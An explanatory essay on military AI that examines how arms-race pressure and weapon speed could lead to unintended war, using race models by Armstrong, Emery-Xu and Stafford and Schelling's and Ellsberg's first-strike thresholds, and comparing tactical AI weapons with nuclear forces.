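# Competition, speed and miscalculation in the military use of AI

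## How competition and speed could lead to war by mistake

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify targets in drone video, steer uncrewed boats and aircraft, sort intelligence and suggest plans to commanders. Most of this software uses machine learning, which means it learns patterns from many examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Many analysts argue that rivalry between states, together with the speed of these systems, raises the risk of a war that neither side wanted.

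A conflict can grow by mistake in two ways. *Accidental escalation* happens when an act nobody ordered, such as a malfunction or a misidentification, makes a conflict grow. In August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by accident. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities. *Inadvertent escalation* happens when a conflict grows because one side reads a deliberate act as more threatening than the other side meant it to be. As United Nations troops pushed into North Korea in late 1950, officials raised the possibility that China would intervene and then dismissed it, but China sent its army in. Cold War strategists studied inadvertent escalation closely, and Johnson (2021) returns to their work in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* to ask whether AI makes the danger worse.

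### Three military uses of AI

An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines them in nearly the same words and, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also covers weapons whose operator can stop an attack but does not have to approve one. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably fits the definition.

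Orders matter here as much as engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, yet in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final call on each attack. American policy does not insist on that. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that officials and commentators often cite a rule requiring a "human in the loop", and that no such rule exists. (He is a political scientist who served in the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024.)

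A *decision-support system* is software that sorts data and recommends targets or actions to a human who decides. For example, it might search a day of drone footage and give an officer a ranked list of probable rocket launchers. The officer can reject the recommendations, but the value of that safeguard depends largely on whether he or she checks them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubt. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) gives the everyday example of a driver who follows a phone's map off a bridge.

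The remaining use is in nuclear warning and command, where software helps to detect a missile attack or to pass on and carry out orders to use nuclear weapons. States have automated parts of this work since the 1960s, long before machine learning, and in 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack that was not happening. Such an error is especially dangerous if a state plans to *launch on warning*, which means firing nuclear weapons when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. A state might adopt this policy because an enemy could destroy its missiles in their silos in the first half-hour. A state has less need to hurry if it has a secure *second-strike capability*, which means nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, such as missile submarines that an enemy cannot find.

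### The argument in four claims

The case that these systems could bring about an unwanted war is a chain:

1. Rivalry pushes states to field AI before they have tested it well.
2. Fast weapons reward the side that acts first and shorten the time for human review.
3. Systems that work on poor data then err, or behave in ways their commanders did not expect.
4. The opponent cannot tell error from intent, and responds.

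Suppose two navies patrol the same disputed strait. One hears that the other is about to deploy armed drone boats, so it sends its own to sea after a shortened trial. Its admirals expect the side that shoots second to lose, so they allow the boats to fire without asking headquarters. One foggy night, the software on a boat classifies flares from the other side's coastguard cutter as a missile launch, and the boat sinks the cutter. The other government has no way of knowing whether anyone ordered the attack that killed its sailors.

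**Early fielding.** The shortened trial reflects a security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls the likely result a "race to the bottom" on safety. Each state cuts its tests because it fears the other will deploy first, which gives the other good reason for the same fear. Competition of this kind may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. The paper considers talk of an "AI arms race" overblown, since military spending on AI was modest when it was published, but it is concerned that states will rush, which they can do without large budgets.

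An obvious objection is that armed forces want weapons that work. Horowitz reports that difficulty in validating AI is a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military, and he thinks that forces can also be too cautious. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature, which probably made their army less effective.

Papers showing that a ministry waived or shortened a test, and gave a rival's progress as the reason, would support the claim. The stated reason matters because a budget deadline or an ongoing war can also lead a ministry to rush testing. Evidence that a state held back programmes after poor test results, while its rival pressed ahead, would count against the claim.

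The *speed premium* is the military advantage a side gains, or believes it gains, by deciding or acting before its opponent. An air-defence crew that identifies an aircraft in two seconds can shoot before a crew that needs twenty. Believing in this advantage is enough to change how a side behaves, even where the real advantage is small.

CNAS describes an "arms race in speed", in which states take humans out of decisions although they would rather keep them there. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster, even if they decided badly. At the extreme, combat would become too fast for anyone to follow, which some American writers call "hyperwar" and Chinese scholars call a battlefield "singularity". A milder and much older step is *pre-delegation*, which means authorising a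 subordinate or a machine in advance to use force under stated conditions. For example, a ship's captain may have standing permission to shoot down any missile heading for the ship.

Fast weapons could also make striking first more tempting. *Pre-emption* means striking first because one believes the other side is about to strike, which is how Israel explained its attack on Egypt's airfields in June 1967. *First-strike stability* exists when neither side would gain enough by striking first to be tempted to do so in a crisis. Two states have this stability if their missile submarines would survive any attack. Fast weapons would weaken it if they could destroy much of an opponent's force before it reacted.

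Speed can also make war by mistake less likely. A defence fast enough to stop an opening salvo gives an attacker less reason to fire it. Horowitz adds that software which recognised a missile launch sooner would give a leader more time to think. The effect of speed therefore depends largely on whether armed forces use the time saved to act sooner or to check. The claim that speed raises the risk gains support if they drop a human approval step when a fast system enters service, or write war plans that call for earlier strikes, and loses support if they keep the approval step and spend the extra minutes on checking.

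Machine-learning systems can make mistakes when the conditions in which they are used differ from the data they were trained on. This difference, called *distribution shift*, makes a system's accuracy in tests a poor guide to its accuracy in use. For example, a program that learned to recognise tanks from photographs taken in the desert may miss them in snow. Such differences arise all the time in war, partly because the enemy is trying to create them. There is hardly any real data on the rarest events, so a program for detecting nuclear attack would have to learn from simulated attacks.

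A system can also cause trouble while working exactly as programmed. CNAS imagines a government that wants its forces to defend a territorial claim without starting a war. A human officer would understand the unstated parts of such an order, but an autonomous patrol boat would just follow its rules. If its radio link failed, nobody could call it back after a ceasefire. If two such boats met, their programs might interact in ways that neither navy foresaw. CNAS wrote in 2021 that even the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance, but language models now can. Even so, a model that can explain such an order may not apply it reliably in a confused encounter at sea.

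The relevant evidence is how a system's error rate in the field compares with its error rate in testing and with the error rate of people doing the same job. The first comparison shows how much accuracy the system lost when it was deployed. Discussions often leave out the second, although tired, angry and badly trained soldiers also make fatal mistakes, as Horowitz notes. A system that made fewer mistakes than people would weaken the claim but not refute it, because a thousand copies of one program can make the same mistake on the same day.

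An observer cannot tell by looking at a drone how much autonomy it has. That makes it hard for the state that sent it to prove that an attack was an accident, and for the victim to rule out that it was ordered. Governments have the same problem with human troops, who sometimes exceed their instructions, but with autonomous systems it is also possible that no person intended the attack.

Confusion alone does not start a war. The other side has to retaliate, and there is less historical evidence for that step than one might expect. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane, and the United States did not retaliate. In January 2024, an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers without leading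 to war between the United States and Iran. The London raid of 1940 and the advance into North Korea widened existing wars rather than starting new ones.

Someone who accepts the four claims can answer that restraint takes time, and a speed premium removes that time. This is a fair answer, but it makes the claim about misreading depend on the claim about speed. It also overlooks that ambiguity might help, because a government that wants peace could accept "malfunction" as an explanation and choose not to retaliate. The claim about misreading would be stronger if there were records of leaders who mistook an accident for an order and retaliated, and weaker if there were clashes involving uncrewed craft that both sides let pass.

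Someone who gave each of the four claims a 70 per cent chance of holding, provided the earlier ones held, would give the whole sequence about a 24 per cent chance. War could also start in other ways. A thoroughly tested system can still misfire, and a government can strike first out of fear even when every machine on both sides is working perfectly. Preventing one step in the sequence would therefore stop it from leading to war but would not remove all of the danger.

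### When to field and when to fire

Much writing on the subject fails to distinguish the pressure to field a system from the pressure to fire first. Fielding pressure affects ministers, procurement officials and test engineers in peacetime, when they must decide over months or years whether a system is ready. Firing pressure affects commanders and heads of government in a crisis, when they may have minutes to decide whether to shoot before the other side does. The economist Thomas Schelling's theory of pre-emption, in which each side's fear of attack increases the other's, is about firing pressure.

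Pressure to field weapons quickly and pressure to decide quickly whether to fire them can each exist without the other. On 28 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo to speed up approvals for weapons that bring down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that it sets a ten-day target for legal reviews of such weapons and tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using them. According to the Pentagon, the memo left the existing rules on operational use unchanged. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 10 November that he had since issued a corrected copy. The memo shows strong pressure to field these weapons but gives little indication of how quickly anyone will fire them. By contrast, a nuclear state that relies on launch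 on warning may have missiles that are decades old and thoroughly tested, but its leader would still have only minutes to decide whether to launch them.

These problems need different remedies. Testing AI systems for longer would not reassure a president who believes that the country's missiles are about to be destroyed, and a hotline between capitals would not fix a badly trained classifier.

The two pressures are connected, because the systems a state fields in peacetime help determine how many minutes its commanders will have in a crisis. CNAS also observes that the temptation to cut testing short has historically been highest just before and during wars, when the pressure to fire is also high. Horowitz expects confidence in second-strike forces to ease both pressures, because a state that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to shoot early or to hand nuclear tasks to software it does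 not trust. He calls this prediction an empirical question for the years ahead.

### What kinds of evidence exist

No war is publicly known to have begun because of military AI. Any evidence of the danger is therefore indirect, and each kind of evidence has its own gap.

Formal models, which treat rival states as players in a game, can show what follows from a set of assumptions but not that real governments fit them. Official strategies and budgets are mainly evidence about the fielding of systems, and the people who write them often want to promote a programme. Accidents with automated warning and air-defence systems involved real weapons and deaths, but mostly with older software that followed fixed rules. AI-assisted targeting in recent wars involves current technology, but much of the record is secret. Those wars had also already started, so they provide better evidence about error than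 about how a war begins.

Experiments and wargames let researchers watch people make decisions, but the participants know nobody will die. Simulations in which language models play the leaders are easy to repeat, but a model's choices may be a poor guide to a president's.

The gap in evidence is widest for nuclear forces. Horowitz says the evidence for an empirical assessment does not yet exist because the integration of AI is at too early a stage. The lack of a known case offers little reassurance, because large-scale military use of AI is recent and the most informative events would be near misses, which armed forces have good reason to keep secret.

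## Formal models of racing and of striking first

Researchers have built mathematical models of the pressure to field a weapon early and the pressure to fire it early. The numbers in these models are invented, so they can't be used to estimate the likelihood of a war. The models can help work out when a sensible government would skimp on safety or attack first, and some of the answers would surprise most people.

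### Racing to field a weapon

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the basic model of a dangerous race. It describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but the model fits any race with a large prize for finishing first, including one between two states developing a weapon.

Each state starts with a fixed capability and decides only how much safety to build in, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a state down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The state with the higher score wins and switches its system on. The system works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. If it fails, the resulting disaster harms both states equally.

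Winning with a system that works is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A state that loses to a rival whose system works gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A state does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

In one example, two states know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.4 ahead and the enmity is 0.8. If the leader chose complete safety, the other state would overtake it by choosing a safety level just below 0.6. Overtaking would give it almost a 60 per cent chance of a prize worth 1, while accepting defeat would give it only 0.2.

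The leader expects this, so it lowers its own safety to 0.5, where the other state gains nothing by overtaking. To win, the other state would now have to cut its safety to just under 0.1, and doing so would be worth about 0.1 to it. Accepting defeat is also worth 0.1, because it brings a 50 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.2. Neither state can do better by changing its choice alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The leader wins, as it would have done without any rivalry, but the chance of disaster is now 50 per cent.

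In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent. If the lead stays at 0.4 and the enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster drops to 20 per cent. In this model, disaster is more likely when the race is closer or the competitors are more hostile.

The risk also depends on what states know about their own and each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues calculated the average risk when states know nobody's capability (not even their own), when they know only their own, and when they know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two states whose capabilities range from 0 to a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

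| Maximum capability | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when states know nothing about their own or each other's capability, because a state that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would win the race. When states know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, and when they also know each other's, those that are nearly level do. Adding competitors usually raises the risk. With a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1, going from two states to five raises it from 0 to 60 per cent when states know nothing, from 33 to 67 per cent when they know their own capability, and from 42 to 67 per cent when they also know each other's.

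In this model the state with the higher score always wins, however small its lead, but real research depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore gave the weaker state some chance of winning. They used a parameter called decisiveness to set how much a lead improves a state's chances. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 88 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 10.

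Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because a state gains little by skimping on safety if the extra progress hardly changes its odds of winning. Openness is more dangerous than secrecy in a very decisive race between bitter enemies, because states that discover they are level cut their precautions sharply. In a less decisive race, openness is safer, because a state that can see it is far behind stops taking risks with safety.

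Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example with an enmity of 0.9, in which openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy once decisiveness rises above about 6. But the difference in risk can be tiny. Under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which describe a perfectly decisive race, the same settings give a risk of about 49 per cent with either secrecy or openness.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also look for these patterns in history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping the United States would give up the race. Since he offered no proof, American officials could only guess at the gap and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

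This is a good example of secrecy making a race worse, but it is weak evidence for the model. The number of missiles rose, but a country can build many missiles and still test them properly. The atomic bomb fits the model better in one respect, because American scientists went ahead with the first test even though some of them still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. But the same paper notes that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, and fear of a German bomb cannot explain those risks.

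The most important number in the model for military AI is probably enmity, which measures how much a state minds losing. Two states can hate each other and still have little to lose in a particular race. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that a state would cut many corners to beat a bitter rival to a slightly better tank or fighter jet, because coming second would do it little harm. Much of the AI now in military use, such as software that finds vehicles in drone video, seems more like a better tank than the first atomic bomb. The model therefore gives less reason to expect a race to the bottom in these systems than the phrase "AI arms race" suggests.

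In 2017 President Vladimir Putin of Russia said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. A government that believes this has high enmity in the model's sense, even if the belief is wrong. It may also overestimate how decisive the race is, which is why Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the danger.

The basic model also assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, but if two navies send out drone boats, either fleet can have an accident. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for this, both states chose less safety, because each state's caution slowed only its own progress while part of the benefit went to its rival. If the enmity is 0.9, both states' precautions count equally and neither knows its capability, each state cuts its safety level by up to 45 per cent.

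### Waiting, and the laggard who will not

The models described so far give states no option to wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, adds this option in a race that runs over several rounds. Two states learn about a technology in steps, and each has some chance of moving up a step in each round. A state can field the most powerful version it knows how to build, field a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster for both states. A state that reaches the top step can field the technology without risk.

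This can make a close race the safer one. A state that has fallen behind, but not hopelessly, may see an immediate gamble as its only chance. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version of the technology that it understands better, so it becomes more careful. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is slightly behind near the end of a race and takes a short cut, when runners who are neck and neck would not risk disqualification. The close race is safer if enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology has a decent chance of working. Otherwise the laggard holds off while it is behind, and the danger grows as it catches up.

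The conflict with the earlier models comes from different assumptions about what a state can do when it is level with its rival. Being level is dangerous if the state can get ahead only by dropping precautions, but if it can also wait a few months and learn, being level gives it a reason to wait. An armed force developing a drone that it expects to improve every year is closer to the second situation, unless it thinks a war is about to start.

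In the draft's model, engineers can also make disaster more likely by making the technology safer. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, a leader and a laggard both hold off if the newest version carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster each time a state fields it. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, they both field it at once. Suppose that engineers reduce the risk from 22 to 16 per cent. The overall chance that the race ends in disaster then rises from about 4 per cent to about 17 per cent, because neither state waits any longer. This effect is called risk compensation, and it also occurs when drivers go faster because they have better brakes. Further improvements below 16 per cent do reduce the overall risk, because both states are already fielding the technology at once.

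All of these models assume that making AI safer slows progress or reduces performance. This is only partly true for weapons, because armed forces want weapons that work. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) think the pressure to deploy unsafe AI in smaller wars depends on how much progress or performance must be given up for safety, and on whether the gains in speed and capability outweigh armed forces' preference for reliable and predictable systems.

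The preference for reliability probably protects best against faults that lose battles. It protects less against faults such as firing on a coastguard cutter in peacetime, which combat trials may never reveal. Testing also takes months regardless of the result, and in wartime armed forces have been willing to accept heavy losses for the sake of speed. Stafford and colleagues cite more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, when the American military was rushing to modernise its aircraft.

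Enmity is the only factor in these models whose effect is consistent, in that more of it never makes a race safer. Openness, a narrow lead and a small improvement in safety can each make a race safer or more dangerous.

### The threshold for striking first

No player in the race models can choose to attack, though the disaster in them could be a war that starts from a malfunction. The historical record does not show that arms races in general lead to war. Among the studies that Emery-Xu and colleagues review, early ones found that rapid arming and the outbreak of war went together, but later ones found this only for some kinds of arms race.

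Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still be led to attack by their expectations of each other. He was interested in a "multiplier" effect, in which a small initial chance of attack grows because each side fears what the other fears. He gave the example of an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

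In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling called the military advantage that makes such fears dangerous the "premium on haste". It is the advantage, if war comes, of being the side that launches it, or at least of hitting back very quickly. This is the nuclear form of the speed premium. It gives someone who believes war is coming a reason not to wait and see, though it does not make anyone want a war.

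A short calculation shows how strong that belief has to be. Measure every outcome against continued peace, which costs nothing. Let a be the cost of striking first, b the cost if the enemy strikes first, and c the cost if both sides strike at the same time. A leader who puts the chance of an enemy attack at p can expect these costs:

- from waiting: p × b
- from striking: (1 − p) × a + p × c

Striking is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)a + pc is less than pb. Solving for p gives the threshold:

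p > a / (a + b − c)

Here a is the loss from starting a war that would not otherwise have happened, and b − c is the extra loss from having waited when the enemy does attack. The threshold is higher for leaders who worry more about starting a needless war than about acting too late.

If a is 20, b is 100 and c is 60, the threshold is 20/60, or 33 per cent. If both sides then acquire faster weapons, each can destroy more of the other's forces before those forces can fire. A side that strikes first loses less, because fewer weapons are fired back at it, while a side that waits and is attacked loses more. If a falls to 10 and b rises to 120 as a result, the threshold drops to 10/70, or 14 per cent.

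Ellsberg (1960), an economist at the RAND Corporation, worked out a similar threshold in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* and called it the "critical risk". He did not give simultaneous attack a separate value, so his formula comes to a/b. With the same numbers, his thresholds would be 20 per cent and 8 per cent. The levels depend on such details, but in both versions faster weapons cut the threshold by more than half.

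In an ordinary week no government believes there is even a 14 per cent chance that its rival is about to attack, so a lower threshold makes little difference until there is a crisis or an alarm.

Suppose a warning system detects 95 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no attack. Before the alarm, the leader puts the chance of an attack at 1 per cent. When the alarm sounds, the leader should raise that estimate to about 16 per cent, because a false alarm is still about five times as likely as a real one. Given the same alarm, a leader with a threshold of 33 per cent waits and one with a threshold of 14 per cent strikes. Ellsberg wrote in 1960 that if the critical risk is low, attacking could seem a rational response to highly ambiguous signs, which any warning system produces from time to time.

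### How fear feeds back

So far one side has taken the other's behaviour as given. But the other side has a threshold too, and each knows roughly what the other's weapons can do.

Suppose that state A knows that state B's threshold has fallen to 14 per cent but does not know how likely B thinks an attack by A is. As far as A knows, B's estimate could be anywhere between 0 and 40 per cent, with every figure equally likely. B will strike if its estimate is above 14 per cent, which is true of nearly 26 of the 40 points, so A faces a 64 per cent chance of attack. That is far above A's own threshold of 14 per cent, so A strikes first. B can follow the same reasoning and therefore has good grounds to fear an attack by A.

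With the slower weapons, when both thresholds were 33 per cent, the same uncertainty would have given A only a 17 per cent chance of being attacked, so A would have waited. The faster weapons lower the threshold for striking first and raise each side's estimate of its chance of being attacked.

With thresholds of 14 per cent, this reasoning leads A to attack as soon as it thinks B's estimate might be as high as 17 per cent, so A's range did not have to reach 40 per cent. With thresholds of 33 per cent, A attacks only if it thinks B's estimate might be as high as 50 per cent. Below those levels, A works out that B will probably wait, B works out the same about A, and both have a reason to stay calm. The feedback is therefore not inevitable, but a moderate crisis that would have passed safely with slow weapons may not do so with fast ones.

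Ellsberg showed how a government could set off this process while trying to strengthen deterrence. He considered a proposal to put American medium-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would do little to deter a Soviet attack, because the Soviet Union could easily destroy them by attacking without warning. But they would make an American first strike more effective. Suffering such a strike would then be worse for the Soviet Union, so the Soviet threshold would fall. Soviet leaders would also see that the United States had more to gain from striking first, so they would think an American attack more likely.

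States do best to avoid weapons that are effective in a first strike but easy to destroy before they are used. An AI-guided drone swarm could be such a weapon, for example if a state kept thousands of drones in a few sheds near a hostile border. How the drones were stored would matter more than their autonomy. Spreading the same drones over hundreds of hidden sites would put much less pressure on either side to act quickly.

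### Testing the assumptions

The threshold is calculated as if a state were one person with one estimate and one set of costs. But Schelling himself described a government in a crisis as an imperfect decision system in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960 (Schelling, 1980). The outcome may depend on who is in the room, which studies the staff have finished and how forcefully certain advisers argue. A subordinate with delegated authority may decide differently than the president would have after consulting others.

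Pre-delegation therefore changes the calculation. If a government authorises ten captains to fire when they believe an attack is imminent, the most nervous captain sets the threshold. Handing the decision to software would remove the nervousness, but it would also fix the threshold in advance, perhaps years earlier and for a different kind of crisis. Two such programs could also trigger each other, as trading algorithms did in the 2010 stock market "flash crash". The formula leaves this out because it assumes that someone weighs the likely losses each time.

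It also does not allow for leaders who want the situation to be a little out of control. Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a risk of war that one does not fully control, to make the other side back down. He imagined a box with a roulette wheel inside that might start a war on any given day until the enemy gave in. He observed that the more automatic such a device is, the less reason the enemy has to test its owner's nerve. A government could value an autonomous weapon for the same reason. Neither side would have wanted the resulting war, but at least one would have created the risk of it deliberately.

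It also matters whether leaders estimate the losses correctly. With the faster weapons, a leader who believes that a is 20 rather than 10 has a threshold of 25 per cent instead of 14. It is easy to misjudge software by this much. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is stronger.

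Rendall and colleagues worry mainly about a race to build AI that far surpasses people, which might find a rival's hidden missile launchers or shoot down its missiles. They report the political scientist James Fearon's objection that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even if the attacker had such an AI. But they add that even unfounded fears of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis, because the threshold is calculated from the costs that leaders expect, even if those leaders are mistaken.

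The assumption that peace involves no loss is also doubtful. Ellsberg noted that a state may begin to see peace as worse than before, for instance if it is losing a limited war or faces an uprising at home. Suppose that continued peace counts as a loss of 10 instead of 0, and that a, b and c keep their original values of 20, 100 and 60. Starting a needless war is then only 10 worse than staying at peace, and the threshold falls from 33 to 20 per cent without any change in weapons. Such a shift in how a state views peace may matter as much as any gain in speed. It suggests that an AI system that is harmless between two contented rivals could be dangerous between two desperate ones.

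A leader in a real crisis also has more choices than attacking or doing nothing, such as dispersing aircraft, putting forces on alert or telephoning the other capital. Ellsberg allowed for this by letting "wait" stand for the best alternative to an attack. An alert may protect a state's forces and so make waiting less dangerous. It may also look like preparation for an attack and so raise the other side's estimate of the chance that it will be attacked. The formula can include both effects, but using it requires predicting how the rival will interpret the alert, which is often the hardest thing to know.

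### When speed helps the defender

The fall from 33 to 14 per cent depends on the assumption that speed favours the attacker, which it may not. Suppose one side installs a fast automated defence that shoots down many of the weapons in an enemy's opening salvo. If this reduces b from 120 to 80 and leaves a at 10 and c at 60, waiting becomes less dangerous and the threshold rises back to 33 per cent.

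The same defence might also stop the few weapons an enemy could fire back after being hit, which would reduce its owner's losses from striking first. If a falls from 10 to 5 and the other two losses stay at 120 and 60, the threshold drops to 8 per cent. A defence that reduces all three losses in the same proportion does not change the threshold.

A defence therefore makes its owner more patient if it can handle a full surprise attack, but more willing to strike first if it can handle only weak retaliation. A defence that protects a state's own retaliatory forces also reassures other states, because it leaves an enemy worse off if it strikes first and adds little to the state's own ability to attack. Ellsberg recommended measures of this type, such as missile submarines and protected or mobile missiles.

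Faster detection can also make war either less or more likely. If software recognises an attack early enough for a state to fire before the enemy's weapons land, then letting the enemy go first is little worse for that state than a simultaneous attack. The difference between b and c shrinks towards zero and the threshold for pre-emption rises towards 100 per cent, so the state has almost no reason to strike on suspicion. But this depends on launch on warning, which means a false alarm can start a war.

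Faster detection is more clearly useful if leaders use the extra time to check the warning. The warning system described earlier raised the estimate from 1 to 16 per cent. If there is time to consult a second sensor with the same error rates and it shows nothing, the estimate falls back to 1 per cent, and even a leader with a threshold of 14 per cent has no reason to strike. If the second sensor also reports an attack, the estimate rises to 78 per cent. The second check separates most false alarms from real attacks and does more to prevent a mistaken war than a large change in the threshold would.

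How long leaders have to decide after an alarm depends on how much warning they get and how long analysts take to assess it. In a hypothetical case, leaders have 30 minutes of warning and analysts need 20 of them, which leaves 10 minutes to decide. If new weapons cut the warning to 10 minutes and new software cuts the assessment to 2, leaders still have 8 minutes. If the weapons get faster but the assessment still takes 20 minutes, they have no time left to decide.

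Schelling's preferred solution, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, was to make haste unnecessary by building strategic forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flash. A state with such forces can wait for a third and a fourth check. Otherwise it has to make the most of the checks it has time for, and the calculation above works only if the sensors make their mistakes independently. Their mistakes are not independent if two radars pass their data to the same classifier, or if two classifiers learned from the same simulated attacks. When the first is wrong, the second is likely to be wrong in the same way, and the leader will see a 78 per cent chance of an attack that is not happening.

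## Tactical AI weapons and strategic nuclear forces compared

Schelling's advice to build forces that can safely wait is easier to follow with missile submarines than with air defences. A submarine that an enemy cannot find can still retaliate a day after an attack, but a ship's defences have to stop a missile before it hits. The table compares strategic nuclear forces with tactical AI weapons, such as drones, automated air defences and software that helps choose targets for conventional strikes.

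| | Tactical AI weapons | Strategic nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one error | Usually a wasted shot or a few deaths, occasionally an airliner | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Number of engagements | Thousands in a month of war | None since 1945 |
| Value of seconds saved | Can decide whether a ship survives | Small if retaliation is secure, larger if missiles are vulnerable |
| Survivability after a first strike | Often poor for the unit under attack | High for hidden submarines, lower for silos and parked bombers |
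| Visibility of capability to the rival | Rivals can count drones but cannot judge the software | Rivals can count most of the forces but cannot locate all of them |
| Incentive to delegate | Strong under heavy attack | Weak, unless a state fears losing its weapons or its leaders |
| Political cost of use | Low, and possibly falling | Extremely high |

### Why air defences cannot wait

In a saturation attack, an enemy sends more missiles or drones at once than a defence can handle. If 30 drones reach a ship within two minutes and an operator needs ten seconds to check each target, the operator can approve only 12 shots, which leaves 18 drones. Software that needs one second per target can deal with all 30 if the ship has enough ammunition. The crew can't absorb the attack and respond later, because the ship's weapons would sink with it.

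*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, normally requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts weapons that defend crewed ships or staffed bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided an operator supervises them and they fire at objects rather than people. The Pentagon is therefore most willing to delegate decisions to weapons when people have the least time to make them. Just Security noted in July 2026 that an update to the directive was pending.

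The threshold formula for striking first, which weighs the loss from a needless attack against the loss from waiting, also works for firing in self-defence. If shooting at a harmless object counts as a loss of 1 and letting a missile through as a loss of 99, the crew should fire whenever the chance of a real missile is above 1 per cent. If the object might be an airliner, and shooting it down would also be a loss of 99, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. The case for automatic fire is therefore strong in the open ocean during a war and much weaker near civilian air routes.

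For a nuclear state with secure submarines, the harms are the other way round. Launching missiles because of a false alarm might do 99 units of harm, while waiting to see whether the alarm is real might do only 1, since the submarines can retaliate either way. The state should then hold back unless it is 99 per cent sure the alarm is real. If all its missiles sit in silos that the enemy could destroy, waiting might also do 99 units of harm, and the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

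Submarines give a government more time to decide only if somebody survives to send them orders. A government that trusts its submarines but not its communications still has a reason to act quickly or to delegate the decision. *On the Precipice* (2026), a paper from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), argues that modernising American nuclear command requires attention to governance and resilience as well as new equipment.

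### Errors, practice and hidden software

American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). If a hypothetical 1 per cent of those strikes had hit the wrong target, there would have been 100 mistakes, or more than three a day. Most mistakes of this kind do not widen a war, and an armed force can learn from them. But if each had a one in a thousand chance of bringing another country into the fighting, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 did so. Nuclear forces do not accumulate small risks in this way, and they also do not get the practice that comes with them.

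The essay argues that armed forces need AI much more for conventional war than for nuclear war. In Iran, American drones circled overhead to catch hidden missiles and drones before Iran could launch them, and both sides then had to work out whether each strike had succeeded. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. That description fits cities and silos but not nuclear missiles on trucks, which move and hide much like the Iranian missiles.

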